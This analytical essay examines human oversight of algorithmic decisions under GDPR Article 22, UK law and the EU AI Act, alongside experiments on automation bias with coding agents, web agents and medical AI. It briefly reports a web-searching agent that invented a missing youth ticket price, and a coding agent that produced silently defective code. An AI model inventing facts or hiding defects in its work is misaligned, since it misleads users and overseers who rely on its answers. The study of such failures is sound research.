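Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so people do not have to object first. The ban does not apply if the organisation needs the decision for a contract with the person, if a law authorises the decision and protects the person, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

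These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Under Article 15, the controller must also give people who ask "meaningful information about the logic involved". National data protection authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people can sue for compensation.

Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, cited in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), require that this involvement be more than symbolic and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Companies therefore have a reason to claim that they have human oversight, since it exempts them from the ban.

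### When the score is the decision

Maria's lender might say that its employee decided, and the bureau might say that it does not decide on loans. The Court of Justice addressed the bureau's argument in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. A lender had refused a German applicant a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. The court held that a bureau itself takes an automated decision by producing a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would leave a gap, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the bureau would not have to explain it.

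Under this ruling, Maria can go to the bureau. The bureau also needs one of the three exceptions, and it usually can't use the one for contracts because it has no contract with the people it scores. The court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. It also did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly". The German court had found that too low a score leads to refusal in almost every case, so it is unclear whether the ruling would apply if a lender followed the score 70% of the time.

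In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court spelled out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. For example, Maria's bureau could tell her that she would have scored 63 without last year's unpaid phone bill.

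A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. This is close to the "qualified transparency" that Pasquale wanted. But an explanation of one score doesn't show error rates. Maria may learn exactly why she scored 52 without finding out that the bureau makes twice as many mistakes about people born abroad.

Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, argues that no supplier contract can transfer the duty of human involvement away from the organisation that decides about a person. That seems right about the lender, but after the SCHUFA ruling the credit bureau may be deciding too. Hennis also offers useful practical tests. Reviewers should be able to reach a different outcome and sometimes do so, see why the system flagged the person, and have enough time, training and standing to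 disagree. Maria's reviewer, who had only a number and ten seconds, lacked the explanation and time these tests require.

### How Dutch courts tested Uber's reviewers

The Amsterdam courts had to decide how much human involvement is enough when Uber drivers challenged the loss of their accounts. Uber argued that an "Operational Risk team" had decided to end an account (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. The appeal court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

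BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes how Uber's software looked for fraud using dozens of rules before two members of the risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's output. Three of the four drivers won because Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Krakow and that the court had no examples of, or figures on, drivers the team had talked to before deciding on their accounts.

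A conversation convinced the court, but a written protocol did not. This is a sensible test for a judge because a conversation leaves evidence, unlike the quality of someone's thinking. But the test is easy to pass, since an interviewer can hold an interview even if they have already decided or have no power to disagree with the software.

The Amsterdam court's ruling on explanations may make companies less open when they add human oversight. Uber had to disclose the factors behind its automated decisions and roughly how much weight each carried, and it could not cite trade secrets to withhold everything. However, Metikoš points out that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had read the right more broadly in 2020, granting an explanation where a person was involved. Under the Amsterdam ruling, a company that adds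 a real reviewer can stop explaining its algorithm, even if its decisions still depend mostly on that algorithm.

The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling. The court ordered Uber to make €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. ADCU, the drivers' union, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information.

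### The 2026 fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

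Uber disputes much of this. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers Uber suspended over suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision.

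The fine shows that breaching Article 22 can cost a company a great deal, but other companies can learn little from it about how good their reviewers must be. The authority found no reviewer, which made this an easier case than the one in 2023. The Amsterdam appeal court also ruled on Uber in January 2026, but Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) shows that the dispute was about whether drivers are employees.

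### Britain allows first and reviews later

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, so an employee who merely confirms a credit score should add little meaningful involvement.

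The main change is that Article 22B by default allows organisations to take significant decisions automatically, unless they use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, or rely on a new legal ground for certain public interests. To use sensitive data, they need either explicit consent or a basis in contract or law combined with a substantial public interest. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The UK's data protection regulator can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

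A British lender could therefore refuse Maria a loan without involving an employee, as long as someone reviewed the refusal when she asked. Green objected that later review helps only people who know about it, and only after the harm is done. The duty to inform partly answers the first point. The second matters more for a driver who has lost an income than for someone who can apply to another lender next week.

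Article 22D lets a minister specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. This could give companies much clearer rules than the Uber judgment does. It could also let a government approve a weak form of review that judges might have rejected. British courts may consider SCHUFA but do not have to follow it, so Maria's claim against the bureau is less certain in the UK.

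### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people for credit, jobs or public benefits, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it.

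Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and how to interpret its output. This is openness towards the lender, and Maria never sees the instructions. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 14(4) lists what the assigned people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

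- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong. The bureau might have to warn the lender that scores are unreliable for people who recently moved to the country.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest item, since a warning on the screen might satisfy it, and people can know about a bias and still have it.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 52 means little until the reviewer knows what share of borrowers with that score fail to repay.
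- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The provider can supply the button, but the lender decides what happens to employees who press it.
- (e) Intervene, or stop the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A lender can safely stop a scoring program if it has another way to assess applicants.

The Act's list of five abilities covers what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power, but not fitting intentions. An overseer whose bonus depends on refusing applicants could have all five abilities. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses.

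Article 26 requires the lender, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell Maria that it used the system in a decision about her. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is. This is slightly unfair, since the Act specifies who must choose the overseer and what qualities to look for. But it sets no minimum time per file, so a lender could easily believe that ten seconds is enough.

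Under Article 27, some deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They include public bodies, private companies providing public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if things go wrong. This resembles the first stage of Green's institutional oversight. There is no second stage, because the deployer must notify a regulator of the results but does not need its approval.

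Article 86 gives Maria a right to get from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision that harms her and of the decision's main elements. It applies even if a human made the decision, so it fills much of the gap that Metikoš found in the GDPR.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. Breaching the main provider duties or Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not list Articles 27 and 86 among the offences that carry these maximum fines, so member states have more say over the penalties for breaching them. People can complain to an authority, but the Act gives them no right to compensation.

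### When the AI Act's duties start

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses for which the rules' start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

| Provision | Applies from |
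|---|---|
| Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27, for uses such as credit, employment and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 is an exception because it is outside the postponed sections. It falls under the general start date that Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives in the amended text. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so Maria probably cannot rely on it before then.

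A further exemption covers existing systems. If a private lender's system is on the market or in service before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. A lender could install a scoring system in November 2027, leave the design alone and avoid these duties indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The European Parliament and Council also softened the duty on organisations to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Organisations now only have to take measures that support such knowledge.

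### The lender under each regime

Maria's position would change if the lender improved its review, for example if the employee spent 20 minutes on each file, read the applicant's payslips and often disagreed with the score.

| Regime | Employee confirms every low score | Employee really decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Banned unless an exception applies. Maria can demand an explanation from the bureau and probably the lender | Article 22 drops out and, on the Amsterdam reading, so does the right to an explanation |
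| UK law | Allowed if no sensitive data is involved. The lender must inform Maria and offer human review | Articles 22B and 22C drop out |
| AI Act, for a new system from December 2027 | The lender probably breaks Article 26. Maria can demand an explanation | The lender probably complies. Maria can still demand an explanation |

The AI Act is the only one of the three under which Maria does not lose her explanation when oversight improves. But it may also have a gap. A deployer is someone who uses a system under its own authority. A lender that runs the bureau's software is clearly a deployer, but one that receives only the number 52 may not be. In that case, Articles 26, 27 and 86 might not bind the organisation that refused Maria.

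### Secret scores in the hands of the state

When a state uses an algorithm, people can also invoke constitutional and human rights. Two courts drew nearly opposite conclusions from not knowing how an algorithm worked.

In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report that included a high COMPAS risk score. The company that made COMPAS treated the software's weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that nobody can challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how it was calculated. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records used to calculate his score, and that the judge remained free to disagree with it.

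The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports with a COMPAS score must warn judges that the weights are secret, that no one had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders as riskier than it should. A judge who reads these warnings still has no way to correct the score. The AI Act's item on automation bias has the same weakness.

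The Dutch system SyRI combined data from many government bodies to flag people for possible benefit and tax fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that cheats could not adapt to them. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, even though human investigators followed up the flags. The court could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, a particular concern because the government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. People also had no way of knowing that the system had flagged them. The court did not decide whether SyRI also violated Article 22 of the GDPR.

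Much of the difference comes from which side had the burden of proof. Loomis had to show that the sentencing was unfair, and secrecy made that harder. In The Hague, the state had to justify intruding on people's private lives, so the same kind of secrecy weakened its case. The Hague court did not require the government to publish everything, and a law with independent checks and notice to the people affected might have been upheld.

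Neither ruling directly protects Maria from a private lender. But American credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, which would help her more than *Loomis* would.

### Agents and the missing decision

Most of these rules assume that a system produces an output and that somebody can review it. Suppose the lender gives Maria's application to an AI agent, which requests documents, checks her accounts and writes to her. At step 40 it misreads a payslip, at step 90 it asks for a document she has already sent, and at step 200 it closes her file as incomplete without ever having refused her a loan. An employee asked to approve the closure would see an orderly file with one document missing.

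Article 22 probably still applies, because the Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that a "decision" can include many acts affecting a person. Having an employee approve the last step would be a poor defence if the mistakes happened much earlier. It would be better to review a sample of complete runs and require approval before any step that is hard to undo.

A pending Dutch class action may test what counts as a "decision" under Article 22. In its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, Stichting WIE International alleges that Uber breaks Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating rides. The foundation commissioned a preliminary estimate, which found that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset had lost hourly income, at an average of €7,508 a year. If the court accepts the claim, Article 22 will cover decisions that nobody could review one by one, and companies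 will have to rely on an exception or redesign their systems.

The AI Act fits agents a little better because it also covers monitoring and stopping a system. But whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, so a general office agent does not become high-risk just because someone could use it for loans. If a lender gives it that job, Article 25 can make the lender the provider, with design duties for software it did not build. Item (e) is also hard to meet, since a stop button cannot recall an email or reverse a payment. An agent's "safe state" has to be built in beforehand, for example by holding payments for an hour.

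The EU expects the Act to cover agents, since the European Parliament and Council included "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that check high-risk systems. They also made the EU's AI Office the supervisor of most systems built by the same company, or corporate group, that developed the underlying model. A lender that uses such an agent would still answer to national authorities, so two regulators might each see only part of what went wrong in a failure.

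### British doubts about the current rules

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In September 2026, after a year-long inquiry, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). People often do not know that AI is affecting their rights, and no single body coordinates the regulators. The committee listed the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections, and called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

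The committee's main complaint about accountability was that developers are too free to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to find risks or prevent harm. This seems right for a small lender that buys scores from a large bureau. But moving all the responsibility to the bureau would be a mistake, because the bureau doesn't control how long the lender's employee spends on Maria's file.

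The Joint Committee on Human Rights said the government's approach focused on the benefits of AI for growth, but included important steps to reduce some risks, especially around national security. It argued that its own proposals need not hold back growth where people can use AI safely. Steps on national security would not help Maria, who might still have to work out which of several regulators to complain to.

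Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, think retaining overall accountability is more important than having a human in the loop. This fits banking quite well, because British banks already have named senior managers who answer to regulators for their part of the business. Such a manager could be responsible for the error rate of all refusals, including those no employee looked at. An EU lender could not rely on this alone, since making a manager accountable does not involve a person in Maria's decision.

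### Two lenders with the same records

Suppose two lenders each turn down 1,000 applicants with low scores, and reviewers at each lender reverse 20 refusals. At the first lender, 20 of the refusals were wrong and the reviewers found all of them. At the second, 200 were wrong and the reviewers in effect picked 20 files at random. On average, they would correct four mistakes, make 16 new ones and leave 196 people wrongly refused.

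Both lenders have trained their reviewers, given them authority to override the score and kept complete logs. Both also interview applicants, which Uber did not do for the three drivers who won their case. A regulator checking these facts against Article 22 or Article 26 would probably find that both lenders comply. To tell the lenders apart, someone would have to know which scores were wrong and compare that with what the reviewers did.

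## Experiments on people who oversee algorithms

At the second lender, reviewers reversed 4 of the 200 wrong refusals and 16 of the 800 correct ones. Both rates are 2%, so reviewers were no more likely to reverse a wrong refusal than a correct one. Nobody has these figures in everyday work, but researchers running an experiment do, often because they planted the errors.

### How to score an overseer

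Psychologists score this kind of task with signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators looking for aircraft on noisy screens. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker applied it in 2024 to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs of AI systems. The overseer's hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs they flag, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs they flag. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for combining the two:

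- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the person tells wrong outputs from correct ones.
- The criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], measures how much evidence the person wants before flagging something.

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The second lender's reviewers have a sensitivity of 0, like anyone who flags files at random. The first lender's perfect rates would make sensitivity infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, which makes the sensitivity about 5.3.

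Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer then reverses 60% of the 50 wrong decisions and 10% of the 950 correct ones. This fixes 30 errors but introduces 95 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 115.

This reviewer is much better than chance, with a sensitivity of about 1.5. But there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so review reduces the number of errors only if the hit rate is more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. At a hit rate of 60%, the false-alarm rate has to stay below about 3.2%. If only 1% of the decisions were wrong, the hit rate would have to be more than 99 times the false-alarm rate.

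Asking the reviewer to be more cautious would help only a little, hardly enough to justify a salary. If missing an error is as bad as spoiling a correct decision, the best policy is to override only on evidence at least 19 times as likely to appear when a decision is wrong as when it is right. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a reviewer with the same sensitivity following this policy would catch about 12% of the wrong decisions and spoil about 0.4% of the right ones, leaving about 47 errors instead of 50.

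As with the benefits caseworker, though, the two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct decision, the original reviewer cuts the total harm from 500 units to 295, despite more than doubling the number of errors. The reviewer does more good than harm if a missed error is at least 3.2 times as harmful as a spoiled decision.

The total of 115 also assumes that every override reverses the decision. If the reviewer instead sent all 125 flagged files to a colleague who always decided correctly, only 20 errors would remain. When a decision has more than two possible answers, an override may replace one wrong answer with another.

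Measuring how well people oversee an algorithm requires knowing the correct answers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the overseers required by Article 14 must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that EU law defines discrimination more by context and judges' intuition than by statistics. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a hiring recommendation was unfair, and nobody could establish which of them was right. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by choosing tasks with a right answer.

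### People checking the work of AI agents

Code suits these experiments because researchers can test whether it works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small Python functions with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed an automatic check in two, with a comment pointing out the problem, and had a silent defect that the check missed in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

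Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check, but in 23 of these it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and missed what it meant. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example did not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. A record that somebody tested the code is therefore weak evidence of oversight unless it includes what they tested.

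Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect after finding it, so the difference may not mean that people should take longer.

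*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of an agent that looks things up on the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent failed to find the youth price and made one up. Only three participants noticed.

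The third study compared the agent's usual step-by-step log with a new display that added a checklist of the task's requirements, showed whether the agent had met each one, and listed the agent's assumptions. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new display (35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48).

The averages for each type of answer imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgments came from fewer false alarms. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds with the new display, instead of 271 with the old log. But when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old log. These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. Still, for any task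 that matters, saving time does not justify a display that makes people more confident when they miss an error.

### Recommendations that discriminate

An overseer may also notice a problem and go along with it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

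Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Those who saw recommendations followed the two AIs equally, and neither very closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

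The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

The generic AI's bias was easy to see. Participants had read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen could show two pluses beside "Male" and two minuses beside "Female".

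The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right, but nobody had told these professionals that preventing discrimination was their job. They earned money by picking good performers, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions" than about people's ability to spot bias.

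### Doctors with misleading advice

In a randomised crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked the same 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament twice, at least two weeks apart. Each clinician had AI help in one of the two rounds, chosen at random. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it.

The clinicians still made 290 errors when using the AI. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, the AI was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

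This percentage is less alarming than it sounds, because it is a share of a much smaller total than the roughly 1,020 errors the same clinicians made in 8,000 readings without the AI. The AI corrected 833 diagnoses and misled clinicians in 132. Some of the 132 may not be due to the AI, since people who read a scan twice sometimes change their minds. In about 64 readings, clinicians switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one while the AI was recommending a wrong one, which its advice can hardly explain. Even so, clinicians were poor judges of the AI's influence on them. In interviews after the test, all of them denied that it had misled them.

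We can also score these clinicians as overseers. The AI alone was wrong in about 9% of readings. The clinicians reached the right diagnosis in about 67% of those cases, and replaced fewer than 1% of the AI's correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Their hit rate was therefore around 100 times their false-alarm rate, and ten times would have been enough to reduce errors.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, had much worse results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

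| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists reached the right rating in about 20% of cases where the suggestion was wrong, and replaced about 20% of the correct suggestions with wrong ratings. Their sensitivity was therefore about zero, like that of the second lender's reviewers. At these rates, 12 errors in 40 suggestions would become about 15 after their review. Very experienced radiologists would leave between 11 and 12 errors, barely an improvement. The scores slightly understate how well radiologists noticed errors, because a radiologist could notice that a suggestion was wrong and then choose another wrong category.

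It is unclear why the knee clinicians did so much better. They saw the AI's confidence in each diagnosis, and the researchers had shown them examples of its mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. But the two tasks also differ in difficulty, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

### Are two heads better than one?

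The knee clinicians and the AI together were right in 96% of readings, compared with about 91% for the AI alone and 87% for the clinicians alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy, and earlier research had suggested that it was unusual.

In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants, and some participants also saw an algorithm's risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), which reviews research on AI and judges, reports that those who saw the score predicted more accurately but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The score lowered false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

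In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people working without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as a warning about badly designed oversight.

An agency that has staff and is considering buying software should compare the pair with its staff, while one that has software and is considering adding a reviewer should compare the pair with the software. Green and Chen's result would justify buying the algorithm and then, if accuracy were all that mattered, removing the person. Performance also varies widely around the average, as the knee clinicians show, so an agency would do well to test its own reviewers on its own cases.

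### Attempts to improve oversight

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the results are disappointing. In a 2023 trial, Jabbour and colleagues had several hundred clinicians in 13 US states diagnose hospital patients from short written cases, some with help from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, or about 9 when it came with an image-based explanation. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), the trial shows that explanations do not solve the problem.

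One reason may be that a sensible explanation can accompany a wrong answer. In the second of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed participants the agent's work as a flowchart, as text with citations, or as a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist, though these percentages are only a rough guide because the tasks differed between displays. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart might show, for example, that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the price.

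Warnings have not worked reliably either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Sterz and colleagues say that training overseers and showing them confidence scores have inconsistent benefits.

Feedback looks more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had really performed. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". However, everyone received the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Participants' confidence hardly changed, which suggests that they learned something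 about the tasks but not much about their own limits.

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the algorithm's. This is one example of a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such designs reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but that people liked the most effective designs least. Staff who dislike a procedure will look for ways around it, and a caseworker can type any first answer and then copy the algorithm's score.

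There is much less evidence on workload limits. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which 12 psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer that the AI graded badly. The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught, or compare a heavy load with a light one. It seems very likely that 15 seconds is too short, but these results don't show how many files a caseworker should review in a day.

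Planting known errors might keep overseers alert, much as airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff watch. The coding experiment was not designed to test this, but its visible failures had a similar effect for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If alertness does fade after a single success, an organisation would have to plant errors constantly, and each one would take up a reviewer's time and might slip into a real decision.

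All of these remedies try to change the person. The alternative is to withhold advice that is likely to mislead. In the knee experiment, clinicians did worse with the AI than without it when the AI put the probability of a torn ligament between roughly 5% and 53%. The researchers estimated that hiding diagnoses with a high risk of misleading people would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this from the existing readings, without running another round, and assumed that clinicians without advice would return to their unaided diagnosis. However, a clinician who knows the system might take the missing advice as a sign that the case is hard.

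Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, explored the same idea for systems that are less accurate for some groups of patients. Withholding advice helps because nobody then needs to notice an error in it. But the designers must know where the AI is weak, and they may not know this for unfamiliar kinds of cases.

### What the laboratory leaves out

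*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The most important artificial feature is probably the high error rate. Half the answers in the web-agent comparison were wrong, as were 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI finding. Researchers have good reason to include so many errors, because with one error in 1,000 cases they would need a very large number of cases to measure how people respond to errors.

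But a reviewer who looks useful in such an experiment may be harmful at work. The table shows a reviewer who always catches 60% of wrong decisions and spoils 3% of correct ones:

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Fixed | Newly created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 21 | 141 |
| 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 5 | 3 | about 30 | about 32 |

As errors became rarer, real reviewers would probably raise fewer false alarms, but they would also catch fewer errors, because attention fades when there is little to find. The agent in the third web study ran on GPT-5, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so real work corresponds to rows further down the table, where errors are rarer.

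The experiments were also short. Each round of the knee experiment took under an hour of reading on average, and the web studies lasted an hour per person. Sessions this short can't reproduce the loss of skill among Bainbridge's operators, which took years. The danger may be greatest for inexperienced people, who did worst in both the coding and the mammogram experiments and would have the fewest chances to improve if they only checked a machine's work.

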